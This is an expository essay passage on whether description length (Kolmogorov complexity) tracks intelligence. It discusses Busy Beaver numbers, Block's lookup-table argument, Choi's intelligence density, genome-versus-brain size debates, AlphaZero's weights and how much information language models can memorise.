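*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) established the five-state value by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and software checked every step of the proof. The paper also reports that some six-state machine runs for more than 2^^^5 steps before halting, which is a tower of 2s whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s. According to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*, the record-holding machine dates from June 2025, while the best lower bound known at the start of 2022 had only 36,535 digits. The forum participant was therefore about right that a few more bits take you from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3, since ten are enough on these machines.

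In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson recalls trying to explain an earlier record, a tower of ten million 10s, to a journalist. He said that many grains of sand would fill about that many copies of the observable universe. Dividing such a number by the number of grains that fit in one universe makes no visible difference to it.

Huge numbers can be described in even fewer bits in a better language. Graham's number is the last in a sequence of 64 numbers. The first is 3^^^^3, and each later one is written as two 3s with as many arrows between them as the previous number. The smallest Turing machine known to run for more steps than Graham's number has 14 states and takes 168 bits to describe. Tromp gives a 49-bit program in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, that computes a number larger than Graham's.

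There is still a largest number that you can name in any given number of bits, and it grows faster than any computable function of the number of bits. *The Busy Beaver Frontier* includes a short proof of the corresponding fact for BB(n), and *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) adds that this holds even after taking the logarithm n times.

Nobody knows the exact value of BB(6). In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) counted 1,094 six-state machines that, as of August 2026, had not been proved either to halt or to run forever. One of them, Antihydra, in effect keeps two counters, which start at 0 and 4. In each round, it adds 2 to the first counter if the second is even or subtracts 1 if the second is odd, then increases the second by about half. It halts only if it has to subtract when the first counter is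 0. Whether this ever happens is an open problem.

Even proof fails for larger machines. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with 748 states, about 18,000 bits in Tromp's encoding, that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, ZF can't prove that this machine runs forever. It therefore can't prove that any particular number of steps is enough to tell which machines of that size halt. Legg's theorem that nobody can certify a very general predictor comes from a similar limit on what can be proved.

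These limits hardly matter for programs that anyone might run. One commenter imagined receiving a 1.01-megabyte file that computes the most steps any program of up to a megabyte takes before halting. With it, you could write a program that calculates the K of any string shorter than a megabyte. If you replace the file with a huge number that has a short name, the method still covers every program that halts within that many steps, including every program that could have finished within the age of the universe.

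### Matter as a limit, and the evidence from brains

Even Lloyd's figure of 10^120 operations can be written in a few characters, so a machine would reach its physical limits long before its size became hard to describe.

Yampolskiy argues that the amount of matter in the universe also sets an upper limit on achievable intelligence, because software needs hardware, more complex systems have more components, and every component takes some matter. This limits N, not K. How much intelligence it allows depends on how well a design uses its parts. An exhaustive search uses them very badly, because doubling the hardware only lets it try programs one bit longer. With 10^120 operations, it could run every program of up to about 400 bits for only one step each.

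Some things may also be impossible to predict in time with any amount of hardware. Salamon and colleagues, citing work by Blum and Stephen Wolfram, suggest that the fastest way to find out what some physical processes will do is to let them run.

Yampolskiy doesn't count extra hardware as recursive self-improvement. A system that buys more memory gets faster, but it doesn't get better at improving itself. It might if it invented a faster kind of memory. However, he thinks that for some classes of hard problems, better solutions will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence.

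We need experiments to tell whether adding more of the same parts makes a practical design more intelligent, and Salamon and colleagues looked for an answer in animals. If intelligence rests on a few general principles, evolution should be able to produce a smarter animal by adding copies of existing brain structures, much as an engineer speeds up a parallel computer by adding more of the same circuits. If it rests on many special tricks, copying shouldn't help much. They compare the second case to a phone book, where no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan directory will produce the numbers in the second half.

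Three studies published between 1993 and 2007 found a correlation between brain size and intelligence, one among people, one among rats, and one across species of non-human primates. In the primates, overall brain size predicted ability better than a measure that corrects for body size. These findings fit the idea that more of the same helps, but they don't establish it. A bigger brain may also be organised differently, and a factor such as good nutrition could increase both brain size and test scores.

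Salamon and colleagues add that complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it isn't very hard to invent. But people are much better at seeing and navigating than at long mental arithmetic, which is odd if a large brain is simply a general-purpose learner with more parts. Salamon and colleagues call their evidence "extremely preliminary" and think it weakly favours simple principles.

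Engineers can test the idea more directly by keeping a design fixed and changing only its size. A larger language model of the same design predicts text better, according to the scaling law, but the code that sets it up is hardly any longer. The description stays short only for the untrained network, because training gives each parameter its own value.

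## The view that a short description is itself a sign of intelligence

A machine that stores a separate answer for every possible question needs an enormously long description, but its answers might look clever. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used such a lookup table to argue that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. People who see a short description as a sign of intelligence think the table's length shows what is wrong with it. They say that if two machines behave alike, the one with the shorter description is more intelligent.

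### A table that passes the Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence from that conversation. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

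The machine would pass any test lasting up to an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. Even if the table had come into existence by accident, the machine would still only look things up. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it.

The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block considers one rough estimate that an hour-long test would need a list of 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

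Someone could then add size to the definition by requiring a machine to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. Block answers that this concedes his point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If the machine only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, a table with clever space-saving might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because our brains may use methods that would become unmanageable on longer tasks.

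### How long a table could last

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but asks what a judge could find out about a machine that has to fit inside the universe. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of conversations a table has to cover. Shieber's very generous estimate is that the universe could store 10^200 bits. Since log₂ 10^200 is about 664, a table that filled the universe would run out of room after some 660 characters, which is less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10^1000 times as much, the table would run out of room within five minutes.

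A machine might get through one conversation by luck, so the judge needs a random sample of conversations. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it responds sensibly in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen conversations is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The judge can't logically prove that the machine isn't a table, but the remaining doubt is negligible.

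The same calculation applies to machines of ordinary size. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A pure conversation table of that size would cover only about 44 characters, or nine words. So if such a model can talk sensibly about arbitrary subjects for an hour, it must somehow compute most of its replies.

A short description doesn't show that a machine works out its answers intelligently. Block had already suggested combining a fairly small table with a set of tricks, such as turning the judge's last remark into a question. He thought such a hybrid might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble in long tests. He also described a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. Its storage needn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, but Block thought it arguably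 wasn't intelligent either. According to Shieber, Block later said that a similar claim about simulating a person's psychology went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument against the test succeeds.

### Prediction and compression

Compression gives a more general reason to associate short descriptions with intelligence. A program that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. If the program gives the next character a probability p, a good code can store that character in about log₂(1/p) bits. A million characters therefore take about 4 million bits if the program usually gives the right character a probability of 1/16, and about 1 million if it usually gives it 1/2.

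Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, explains why a test of prediction should favour short descriptions. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because the kth term seems to be 2k. But the formula

2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next term is 58. Both formulas fit the data, and we prefer 10 because the formula behind it is simpler. Halmes reports that José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built a test out of such sequences and found that people's scores were closely related to their IQ.

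Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, trace the idea to Gregory Chaitin, who proposed basing formal definitions of intelligence on algorithmic complexity. They place Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI in the same tradition. In their experiments, they asked language models for formulas or programs that would generate given sequences of numbers. The answers became longer as the sequences became more complex, and some programs simply printed the sequence. Such a program is a small lookup table, which is a poor answer unless the sequence is random. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

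In all these cases the short description describes the data, and the machine that finds it could be enormous. Hutter's prize for compressing text from Wikipedia also counts the machine's own size, because the score includes both the compressed file and the decompressor (the program that restores the text). Adding 1,000 bytes of spelling rules to the decompressor therefore improves the score only if they shorten the file by more than 1,000 bytes. If the decompressor weren't counted, an entrant could put the whole text in it and submit an empty file.

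The rule doesn't always favour a small program. A one-gigabyte decompressor is useless for compressing one gigabyte of text, but it might easily save more than a gigabyte when compressing a thousand gigabytes. The Legg-Hutter score, by contrast, doesn't depend on the agent's size.

### Choi's intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns the preference for short machines into a number. He defines the intelligence density of a machine S as

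I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

N is the number of independent outputs that S can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help you describe the other more briefly. C is the length in bits of the machine's program and stored data. C excludes working memory, such as the paper someone uses for long multiplication.

A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits in all. A table for numbers of up to two digits has 10,000 entries. At the same 7 bits per entry, it is a hundred times as long, but log₂ N, where N is the number of pairs covered, only doubles. The usual school method needs the small table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits, or about 800 bits in all. There are about 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so the method's density, log₂ N divided by its length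 in bits, is roughly 6.6n/800, which rises without limit as n grows.

| Machine | C in bits | log₂ N | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit multiplication table | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
| Two-digit multiplication table | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| School method, two-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| School method, 1,000-digit numbers | 800 | 6,644 | 8.3 |
| Conversation table | about 10^403 | 1,300 | about 10^−400 |

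The last row is Choi's version of Block's machine. It covers conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which makes 10^400 entries, and each entry is a reply of about 1,300 bits. (For the two-digit table, Choi's paper gives a density of 0.00005, which doesn't follow from his own figures. The larger products also need up to 14 bits, so the true value is somewhat below 0.0002.)

Choi is most interested in how the density changes as the problems get bigger. By his definition, a machine *knows* a domain if its description stays fixed while the number of its independent outputs grows without limit, as with the school method of multiplication. A machine that has to store more for every new answer, such as a multiplication table of any size, only memorises.

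An adder circuit falls in between. To add two n-bit numbers, it needs a small group of gates for each binary digit, so the length of its description grows in proportion to n. There are 2^(2n) pairs of inputs, so log₂ N is 2n. If each group of gates takes 20 bits to describe, the density is 2n/20n, or 0.1, at every width. (Counting distinct sums instead of input pairs roughly halves the density at every width.) Choi says that the circuit computes addition without knowing it. A 64-bit adder and a short addition program give the same answers for all 64-bit numbers, but only the program can also add longer ones.

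He thinks language models and human brains both cover many domains because their descriptions are large but fixed. To test this, a judge would choose a problem too big for the machine to have stored its answer, and check whether each step follows from the previous one by a regular rule.

### Length as written, and K

Choi's C can't be K, at least in his worked cases. Suppose a program imitates Aunt Bertha perfectly, and somebody uses it to fill in a table with one reply to every conversation of up to an hour. The program generates the table, so the table's K is hardly larger than the program's. You can call the table less intelligent than the program because of its length only if you count its length as written.

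The same problem affects the adder. Its gates form a repeating pattern, so its K grows only about as fast as log n. If C were K, the density would grow roughly as n/log n, without limit, and the series of ever wider adders would count as knowing addition. Choi's opposite verdict depends on counting every copy of the repeated part. He could reply that a particular 64-bit adder contains no instructions for building a wider one, so the knowledge of how to continue the pattern belongs to the engineer.

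A program's length as written also depends on the programmer's style, so a clumsy program for multiplication has a lower density than a neat one that does the same thing. Choi accepts this but points out that the clumsy program still counts as knowing multiplication by his criterion, because its length doesn't grow with the numbers it multiplies.

### Multipliers, echoes and capital cities

The school method of multiplication has no upper limit on its density, though nobody would call it a mind. Choi puts the information in a human brain at about 10^14 bits, so the density for a person who multiplies 1,000-digit numbers on paper is about 7 × 10^−11, roughly a hundred billion times lower than for the 800-bit routine. Choi replies that low density in any one domain results from breadth, since the brain also talks, plays chess and recognises faces. Outputs from unrelated domains are independent,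 so a machine gets credit for each domain it covers. But the criterion tests only whether a machine knows a given domain, and by that standard the routine and the person both know multiplication.

A program that repeats whatever you type causes a worse problem. It is shorter than any multiplication routine, and different inputs give independent outputs, so its density also rises without limit. Choi excludes pseudo-random generators because each output determines the next, but this doesn't exclude the echo program. He admits that a truly random source technically meets the criterion, and says that correctness decides whether a machine's outputs serve any purpose. But the echo program always copies correctly, so requiring correctness doesn't exclude it either.

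Density is designed not to measure correctness. If one carrying rule in the multiplication routine is wrong, the routine may produce just as many independent outputs, nearly all of them false. Choi calls such a machine a poorly calibrated generaliser, not an unintelligent one. By contrast, an agent that acted on false answers would lose reward on the Legg-Hutter score.

The ratio also leaves out speed. A program that multiplies by repeated addition needs no multiplication table, so it can be shorter and have a higher density than the school method. But it might need 10^20 additions to multiply two 20-digit numbers, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion additions a second. The school method needs only 400 single-digit products and some additions. Choi agrees that people judge intelligence partly by speed. He says that storing common results gives up some density to gain speed, and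 that a machine can know a domain with or without such a store. His position is consistent, but it means that the machine with the highest density may be too slow to be useful.

Adding facts to a machine also lowers its density, even when they make it more able. Adding the capitals of 200 countries to the multiplication routine, at 50 bits each, raises C from 800 to 10,800 bits. Counting the capitals as a separate domain adds log₂ 200, or about 7.6, to log₂ N. For 1,000-digit numbers, the density falls from 8.3 to about 0.6, although the new program can do everything the old one could and also name capitals. Choi's remark about the disadvantage of breadth applies here too. But a list of capitals is a finite domain, so a machine or person could only memorise it, not know it in Choi's sense.

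The Hutter Prize handles facts better. Storing "the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar" takes a few hundred bits, so the fact is worth including only if the text mentions it often enough for better predictions to save more bits than that.

Choi also faces the objection that he has simply redefined intelligence. He answers that there is no agreed definition, and that density measures something real whatever we call it. He distinguishes knowing from understanding, which he defines as acquiring a method for a new domain or changing an old one, and he suggests the Legg-Hutter score as a measure of understanding. Much of what people mean by intelligence is understanding in this sense, including any ability a machine might have to improve itself.

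### Agreement and conflict with the other two views

The third view is compatible with Legg's lower bound, because the view compares machines of equal ability, while the bound concerns differences in ability. If Choi's criterion also required correctness, Legg's theorem would imply that no machine can know prediction in general, because any predictor of fixed length fails to learn some sequence once the permitted complexity is high enough.

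They conflict if someone uses shortness to rank machines of different ability. Anyone who compares the shortest predictors at each level of ability and prefers shorter descriptions will soon be choosing the weaker predictors.

Supporters of the third view and those who say that size reveals almost nothing agree that extra bits needn't add ability. The latter group's standard counterexample, the predictor that always answers 0, doesn't refute Choi. The predictor has only one output, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so its density is zero.

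They can still deny that density measures ability. A table and a short program that gave the same answers equally quickly would be equally useful to anyone who questioned them. The program is more intelligent only if intelligence depends on how a machine gets its answers as well as on what they are, which is what Block set out to show.

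## Which description to count, the starting design or the mind after learning

An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions in another program. A simple one might take 10,000 bits, and its K stays the same whatever it runs. It can play chess when given a chess program, or answer questions when given a trained language model. By itself the interpreter has a tiny description and no skills, but together with its data it can have any ability that a program can have, and a description of any length.

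A commenter on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* argued that Kolmogorov complexity is a distraction until somebody says whether it is measured for "the program alone, or the program and the data it gets". The commenter thought the size of the program alone was irrelevant because an intelligent machine learns from its surroundings. The combined size of the program and its data has no fixed limit as long as the machine can keep making observations.

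Another commenter pointed out that the data needn't be inside the machine. A program that consults Wikipedia can answer questions whose answers appear nowhere in its code. Either its description must include Wikipedia and anyone who might edit an article just before the program reads it, or K of the program doesn't fully capture what it can do.

### How much learning can add

The non-growth bound implies that a learned state can have a much higher K than the starting design only if the extra bits come from observations or random numbers.

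A participant in a forum discussion expressed the same idea by counting outcomes. There are about 2^N programs of N bits, so programs of that length that never interact with the world have about 2^N possible outputs. If a program has made O bits of observations and taken A bits of actions, there are more like 2^(N+O+A) possible outcomes. The participant added that this is an overestimate, because the exponent should add only the joint entropy of the observations and actions to N. For example, a deterministic program's actions follow from its code and observations, so A adds nothing.

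The participant found this both hopeful and worrying. Any good AI will do things too complex for anyone to have programmed in advance, but programmers still choose among only 2^N programs. If they want a machine to behave in a complicated way in many different environments, that complexity probably has to come from the code, and a small error in the code could lead to a completely different outcome.

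### The genome and the wiring of the brain

The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compares the size of the genome with that of a list of the brain's connections. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than a thousand synapses each, or at least 10^14 synapses. Naming the neuron at the far end of a synapse takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits. The full list therefore takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the size of the genome. *Lost in translation* uses an estimate of only one bit per synapse, which still makes the list about 16,000 times the size of the genome.

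Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't affect the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which takes 302², or about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome has about 200 million. But a mammal's genome can only contain rules for growing a brain. A simple rule would be "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours". Zador's more interesting example is a rule for finding, given the rules of Go, the network that plays the game as well as possible.

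The 3.7 × 10^15 bits are the length of a list of the brain's connections, not the list's K. A list of the connections in a regular grid of the same size would be just as long, though a one-line rule could generate it. The bottleneck shows that the brain's wiring either follows from fairly short rules or gets most of its information from somewhere else, such as experience or accidents of growth. It doesn't show that the brain has a large K.

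Zador thinks the rules account for much of what animals can do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. He also doubts that children learn to recognise objects mainly from being told what they are. One image system he cites needed about ten million labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every second for nearly four months to get as many.

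He suggests that the small size of the human genome may even be an advantage, because it forces evolution to keep rules that work in many situations instead of storing details. The genome could have been much larger, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times as large as ours.

### Networks grown from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on artificial networks. They used a small network as the genome. It takes the binary labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons sets all the connection strengths in the larger network.

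To find a good genome, they briefly trained the large network on a task, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They replaced the large network's connections with the small network's approximations and repeated the cycle, running it 500 times for handwritten digits. They then tested the large network as generated by the small one, before any further training.

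| Task | Numbers in the large network | Reduction in size | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

The smallest genome has 613 numbers, or about 20,000 bits at 32 bits each, while the network it generates has 20 million bits. The K of this network, which recognises 79% of the digits, is therefore at most about 20,000 bits plus some fixed code. Counting its connections would give an estimate a thousand times larger. On the video game BeamRider, the network still played nearly perfectly from the start when its genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network itself.

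The results are less clear on whether a short genome captures general rules. A network that started with the digit genome learned to recognise pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random values. But the photograph genome, which had 92 times fewer numbers than the full trained network, helped a network learn to read house numbers as much as a copy of the full network did. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first two layers, the compressed version led to faster learning than the direct copy.

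They also trained a simulated cheetah to run. With ordinary training, it often moved in odd ways, such as sliding on its back, but it ran normally when controlled by networks grown from a genome about five times smaller. These networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. This gives some support to the view that a short description is a sign of intelligence, since the shorter descriptions seem to have kept the methods that worked more widely.

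The procedure is unrealistic as a model of evolution because what each large network learns in its lifetime feeds back into the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this, but used the procedure because it is much faster than waiting for random mutations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the genome specifies a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of a single value. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports similar compression in networks with feedback loops and suggests that a network's size may be partly independent of how difficult its task is.

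### Genome sizes across species

If the size of the starting design determined ability, animals with larger genomes should be more intelligent. Warren D. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, lists sizes that show no such pattern:

| Species | Genome in bits | Genes |
|---|---|---|
| Whisk fern | 500 billion | not given |
| Lungfish | 200 billion | not given |
| Human | 6.5 billion | 23,000 |
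| Mouse | 6.0 billion | 27,000 |
| Pufferfish | 0.8 billion | 23,000 |
| Fruit fly | 0.26 billion | 14,000 |
| *C. elegans* | 0.2 billion | 20,000 |

A genome's length can far exceed its K. A 600-bit stretch of DNA called Alu occurs more than a million times in the human genome and makes up about 11% of it. A short description could give the stretch once and then list where the copies differ. Smith thinks that about 98% of human DNA does nothing useful, which would leave roughly 100 million bits. Genome sizes might follow ability more closely without the useless parts, but gene counts don't support this, since people have fewer genes than mice and hardly more than a worm 1 millimetre long.

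Smith tried to estimate how much of the human description is responsible for intelligence. He treated a cell as a network of chemicals that affect each other's concentrations. In his simpler model, a human cell has 23,000 proteins and 10,000 other important chemicals, and two other chemicals directly affect each one. Listing the links, their strengths and the starting concentrations takes about 2.4 million bits. A larger model, which also counts the pieces from which cells assemble their proteins, takes 32.4 million bits. He then kept only 2% of each total, because people and chimpanzees share about 98% of their DNA. That leaves 6 kilobytes in the simpler model or 81 in the larger one as the "blueprint" for human intelligence, and he thinks either figure could be off by a factor of four.

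This figure estimates how much you would have to add to a description of a chimpanzee to describe human intelligence, although he calls it an upper bound on the K of human intelligence. Mathematicians write the length of such an addition as K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. A chimpanzee can already see, remember, plan and learn, so most of what a programmer would have to write is in y. The result still suggests that a small change to a starting design can make a large difference to what it can learn.

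Smith noted that most attempts at artificial intelligence were much larger than his blueprint. The compressed source code of ALICE, a chatbot that won several Turing test contests, took up 1.8 megabytes. Two programs fell between his estimates: Hayek, a 75-kilobyte learning program, and the 22 kilobytes of universal grammar rules in PAPPI, a language program. He thought this might mean that their developers were on the right track. This argument is very weak, because his table also includes a 16-kilobyte program that divides polygons into triangles.

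The blueprint is also small compared with what a person learns. Smith estimates that people retain about 5 bits a second while reading or listening. At that rate, a person reading for 16 hours a day would retain 2.4 million bits in about eight days and 32.4 million in less than four months. He thinks a typical person stores about 10^10 bits over a lifetime. He concludes that most of the information behind human intelligence comes from culture, and that genes provide what people need to build a culture and learn from it.

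### Kurzweil and Myers on a million lines of code

In August 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers argued about whether we can use the size of the genome to estimate how complex the brain is. According to press reports of a talk by Kurzweil, he calculated that the genome has about 800 million bytes, which compress to 50 million because so much of it is repetitive. He estimated that about half of that concerns the brain, and that 25 million bytes is roughly a million lines of code.

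Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, replied that the genome doesn't contain the design of the brain. He said the genome is the data and the program is the development of the organism, in which cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids whose effects depend on how it interacts with several other proteins. Biologists had to discover these effects by experiment because they couldn't work them out from the sequence.

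Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He meant only that the information in the genome limits the information in the brain before it interacts with its environment. He added that much of the brain's structure is repeated. For instance, a module of four types of neuron occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, denied that the genome sets any such limit, because later activities and interactions keep adding information. He compared Kurzweil's argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple. He also objected that each neuron is unique, even among neurons of the same type, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences.

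The comparison with a processor doesn't refute Kurzweil's claim about the brain before it has any experience, because software comes from outside the processor and so counts as data, and the bound allows data to add any number of bits. If interactions between cells follow from the laws of chemistry and the contents of the fertilised egg, they add nothing to K beyond a description of those laws and that egg, however hard the outcome is to calculate. A protein's behaviour might take years of computing to work out and still add no bits. Much of Myers's argument is therefore about how hard development is to predict, which K doesn't measure.

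He is right about the brain that people actually have. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a neurologist assessing the debate writes that a brain doesn't exist before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs input from the eyes to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to spoken language. The neurologist also objects that you can't describe the cortex by describing one module and adding "repeat a billion times", because each copy has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

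Those connections need a long description only if they don't follow from simple rules. Some differences between neurons may also be accidents that don't affect what a brain can do. If so, describing an exact copy of a brain would take more bits than describing an equally intelligent one. Nobody knows how many of the bits in an adult brain describe such accidents.

A participant in a forum discussion of the dispute thought Myers must be wrong about the brain's design unless people inherit a lot of information from something other than DNA. Another gave a better reason to doubt Kurzweil's forecast that we would understand the brain within two decades. This participant argued that even if a million lines of code are enough, somebody has to find the right program among the 2^200,000,000 possible programs of that length, assuming 25 bytes a line.

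### What AlphaZero's weights contain

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. The games' rules and the training method are simple, yet the trained networks are large and play better than any human. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a puzzle for information theory.

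Suppose the network for one game has 50 million weights of 32 bits each, or 1.6 billion bits in total. If training is deterministic, the rules of the game, the training program, the seed for the pseudo-random numbers and the number of training steps specify every weight exactly. Suppose also that the rules and the program, with all the software they rely on, take 10 million bits. The seed takes 64 bits and the number of steps about 20, so K of the trained network is at most about 10 million bits, less than a hundredth of its length as written. The software would probably be much shorter if somebody rewrote it for brevity instead of speed.

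A real training run usually isn't deterministic. It uses many processors at once, and small differences in their timing can change which games the network learns from and in what order. A description of the exact weights then has to include a record of those timing differences, which could be long. This doesn't matter much for the relation between size and ability, because a run with the timing fixed should produce a player about as strong, with slightly different weights and a small K.

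So a large learned state can have a small K, even if training has set every number in it and randomly changing many of them would ruin the play. A short program can produce billions of bits, as with the digits of pi. The network's skill came from working out the consequences of the rules.

Someone with only the short description would have to repeat the entire training before making the first move. K doesn't count that computation. Finzi and colleagues therefore think that saying AlphaZero learned almost nothing misses the point, and they propose a measure, epiplexity, that takes limited computing into account.

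### What a language model stores

A language model's training program is also fairly short, but the model learns from an enormous amount of text, and no short program generates the facts in that text. This gives two upper bounds on its K:

K(trained model) ≤ bits in the weights + c

K(trained model) ≤ K(training program) + K(training text) + K(seed) + c

The constants cover the code that runs the network or repeats the training, and the second bound again assumes deterministic training. The smaller bound limits K. For AlphaZero, the description of the training is much shorter than the weights. For language models, the weights are usually shorter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion parameters, which take 32 gigabytes, and 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. They put the text at about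 7 terabytes. That seems too low, since four characters a token would make about 60 terabytes, but even 7 terabytes is over 200 times the size of the weights.

The weights might still contain much less information than their length suggests. To find out how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences, in which every token was equally likely and independent of the others. These sequences have no patterns, so a model can only predict them by memorising them. If a set of sequences contains 10 million bits, and a good code using the trained model's predictions can record it in 6 million, the model must hold 4 million bits about the set. Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets until the amount they held stopped rising.

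The amount of information that GPT-type models stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models with 16-bit parameters stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and models with 32-bit parameters stored 3.83. Doubling the size of each parameter therefore increased the models' capacity by only 9%.

The amount of information a model stores about random training data is also a lower bound on its K. If K were smaller, we could use the model to describe the data in fewer bits than they contain, which is almost certainly impossible. The size of the weights gives an upper bound, so we can estimate K roughly, which is rare for a trained network. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, and its weights take 110 million bits at 16 bits each. Its K is therefore between about 25 million and 110 million bits, apart from the code that runs it.

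Facts seem to take up slightly more room than random sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on made-up biographies and found that the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this result with the one for random sequences into a range of 2 to 4 bits, and uses what a model knows to estimate how many parameters it has when its developer keeps the number secret.

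*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding each parameter to 8 bits hardly reduced the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model full of unrelated facts could therefore hold about 2 gigabytes of knowledge, and an 8-bit version, which takes 8 gigabytes, would keep nearly all of it. They also found that when a network with 32 groups of parameters used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, capacity fell by a factor of just 1.3. So how much a model can know depends much more on how many parameters it stores than on how many it uses at once.

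These figures depend on training. Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers underestimated capacity by training too briefly and not adjusting their settings carefully enough. They showed small one-layer networks each fact up to 40,000 times and looked for the narrowest network that could memorise all the facts. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts.

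The logarithmic law covers only part of the network's description. Basareh and colleagues give the network a separate list of numbers for every name that occurs in the facts. The law describes the width of these lists and the size of the rest of the network, but not the number of lists. The total number of parameters therefore grows at least as fast as the number of names, which in their experiments grows with the number of facts. No training method can make a slowly growing description store an exponentially growing number of random facts, because b bits can describe only 2^b different networks, too few to store every possible set of random facts with more than b bits of information.

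The limit also affects how models learn. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised passages until their capacity was nearly full. When given more text than they could hold, they memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. An 8-billion-parameter model can store under 4 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, so it has to find patterns in terabytes of text. Zador expects the small genome to have the same effect on evolution.

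### Which description each view relies on

Legg's lower bound applies to a starting design, because K excludes anything his predictors learn from earlier symbols. But the bound depends on sequences that are practically impossible to compute. The human genome would fit on a compact disc with some compression, AlphaZero's training program is smaller still, and the whisk fern's genome is far larger than either. Counting the starting design therefore favours the view that size is almost no guide to ability.

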